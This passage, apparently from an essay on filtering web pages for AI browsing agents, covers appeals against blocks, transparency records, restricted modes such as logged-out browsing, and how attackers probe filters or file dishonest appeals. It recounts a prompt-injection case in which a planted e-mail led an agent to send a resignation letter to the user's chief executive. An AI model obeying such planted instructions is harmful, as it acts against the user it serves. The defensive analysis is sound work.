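A corrected verdict must also reach the agent. Wing and colleagues suggest that other computers store a blocked DNS answer for as little as 10 seconds where verdicts change often, and 30 to 60 seconds elsewhere. An agent's tools could apply similar limits to the blocks they store.

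### A route of appeal

Agents don't file complaints, so the operator has to make it easy for people to complain. At the end of a task, the agent could list the pages it couldn't open and give the user a button to dispute each block. A user who knows the bakery can then report the mistake without having to find it first.

Site owners need a way to check whether a filter blocks them. Quad9 explains in its documentation how to do this for its DNS service. Owners should also be able to appeal without having to open an account with the filter's vendor, which the Immich team had to do with Google. Someone other than the person who added the blocklist entry should review the appeal by a fixed deadline. If the appeal succeeds, the filter's operator should look for other entries with the same cause and notify whoever runs the feed that supplied them.

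A public record would help owners and users find out why a block exists. *DNS Filtering Transparency* (Nottingham and Adrian, 2026) proposes that a DNS server send an identifier for an entry in a public database, such as Lumen, which tracks legally required blocks. The application would use its own register of databases to turn the identifier into a link, so the server couldn't send users to an arbitrary address.

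Looking up such an entry can reveal that a particular user tried to visit a sensitive site. Nottingham and Adrian therefore forbid applications from opening the link automatically, except through a service that protects the user's privacy. An agent should likewise show the link to the user instead of opening it.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

An operator can also open a suspicious page with restrictions, such as fetching it without the user's credentials. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends using the Atlas browser's agent in "logged-out mode" whenever a task doesn't require the user's accounts. A hostile page then can't get the agent to act in those accounts, although it can still give the agent false information.

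This can change the decision considerably. Suppose that removing credentials reduces the cost of a harmful page from 200 to 5, and that the restriction costs 0.1 when the page is harmless. The expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Open normally | 200*p* |
| Open without credentials | 5*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) |
| Block | 1 − *p* |

Opening the page without credentials has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.05% and 15%. Without this option, the agent would have to block every page with *p* above 0.5%. The benefit is smaller for pages that require a login, since the agent can't read them without one.

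Another option is to give the agent the page's text but disable the links and buttons. It could then read an article without following a pop-up to a fake sign-in page. Lakera's customers can do something similar by redacting a flagged link and keeping the rest of the text. But disabling links and buttons also stops the agent from continuing to the next page, so it is a poor choice for search results or online shops.

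The operator can also restrict what the agent does after it reads a suspicious page, for example by stopping it from sending e-mail or running commands until the task ends. The closest test results are for DeAction, whose corrections left agents completing about as many harmless tasks as before. However, DeAction checks every action, so these results don't measure the effect of a restriction that starts only after a suspicious page.

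Finally, the agent can ask the user. OpenAI designed Atlas to request confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an e-mail. In one attack that OpenAI found in its own tests, a planted e-mail told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the e-mail and sent the letter. If the agent had shown the user the letter first, the user could have stopped it.

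OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks logged-out mode or confirmations prevent, or how often they disrupt harmless tasks. Lakera's documentation gives no such figures for redaction either. The case for these responses is therefore based mainly on reasoning about trade-offs.

### Probing, dishonest appeals and new attack pages

Giving reasons for blocks could help attackers test a filter, but a short reason such as "phishing" adds little to what they can already learn by sending an agent a link and checking the server's log for a visit. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that code 18 may reveal that a domain is on a blocklist, and Aaron notes that publishing a whole list may be impractical.

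Detailed feedback from a classifier is riskier, because attackers can use it to rewrite their pages, as the simulated attacker did in the pop-up tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues. An operator should therefore reveal the category of a block but not the words or features that triggered it. The operator can also give the address of the offending page to an owner who proves control of the domain. A criminal owner would already know about the page and would learn only that someone had found it.

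Criminals can also file appeals. Suppose half of a list's entries are harmful, and 20% of innocent owners appeal but only 2% of criminals do. About 9% of the appeals then concern harmful pages. At that rate, the agent that only reads could open an appealed page during the review, while the agent with passwords should wait. If criminals learn that an appeal lifts the block, they may appeal as often as innocent owners. Half of the appeals would then concern harmful pages, and both agents should wait for the review.

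The reviewer should rescan the page instead of relying on the owner's explanation, and scan it again after lifting the block, because a criminal can remove a phishing page for the review and restore it afterwards. Wing and colleagues warn that a malicious DNS server could give a user fake contact details that lead to an attacker, who might persuade the user to install malware. They therefore advise software to show contact details only if it trusts the server.

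The objection to narrow entries is harder to answer, because an attacker whose page is listed can create another on the same host within seconds, and some of these new pages will get through. When several appear on one host, the operator can broaden the entry for a few days and then check whether the attack has stopped. During that time, agents can still read the host's harmless sites by opening its unlisted pages without credentials.
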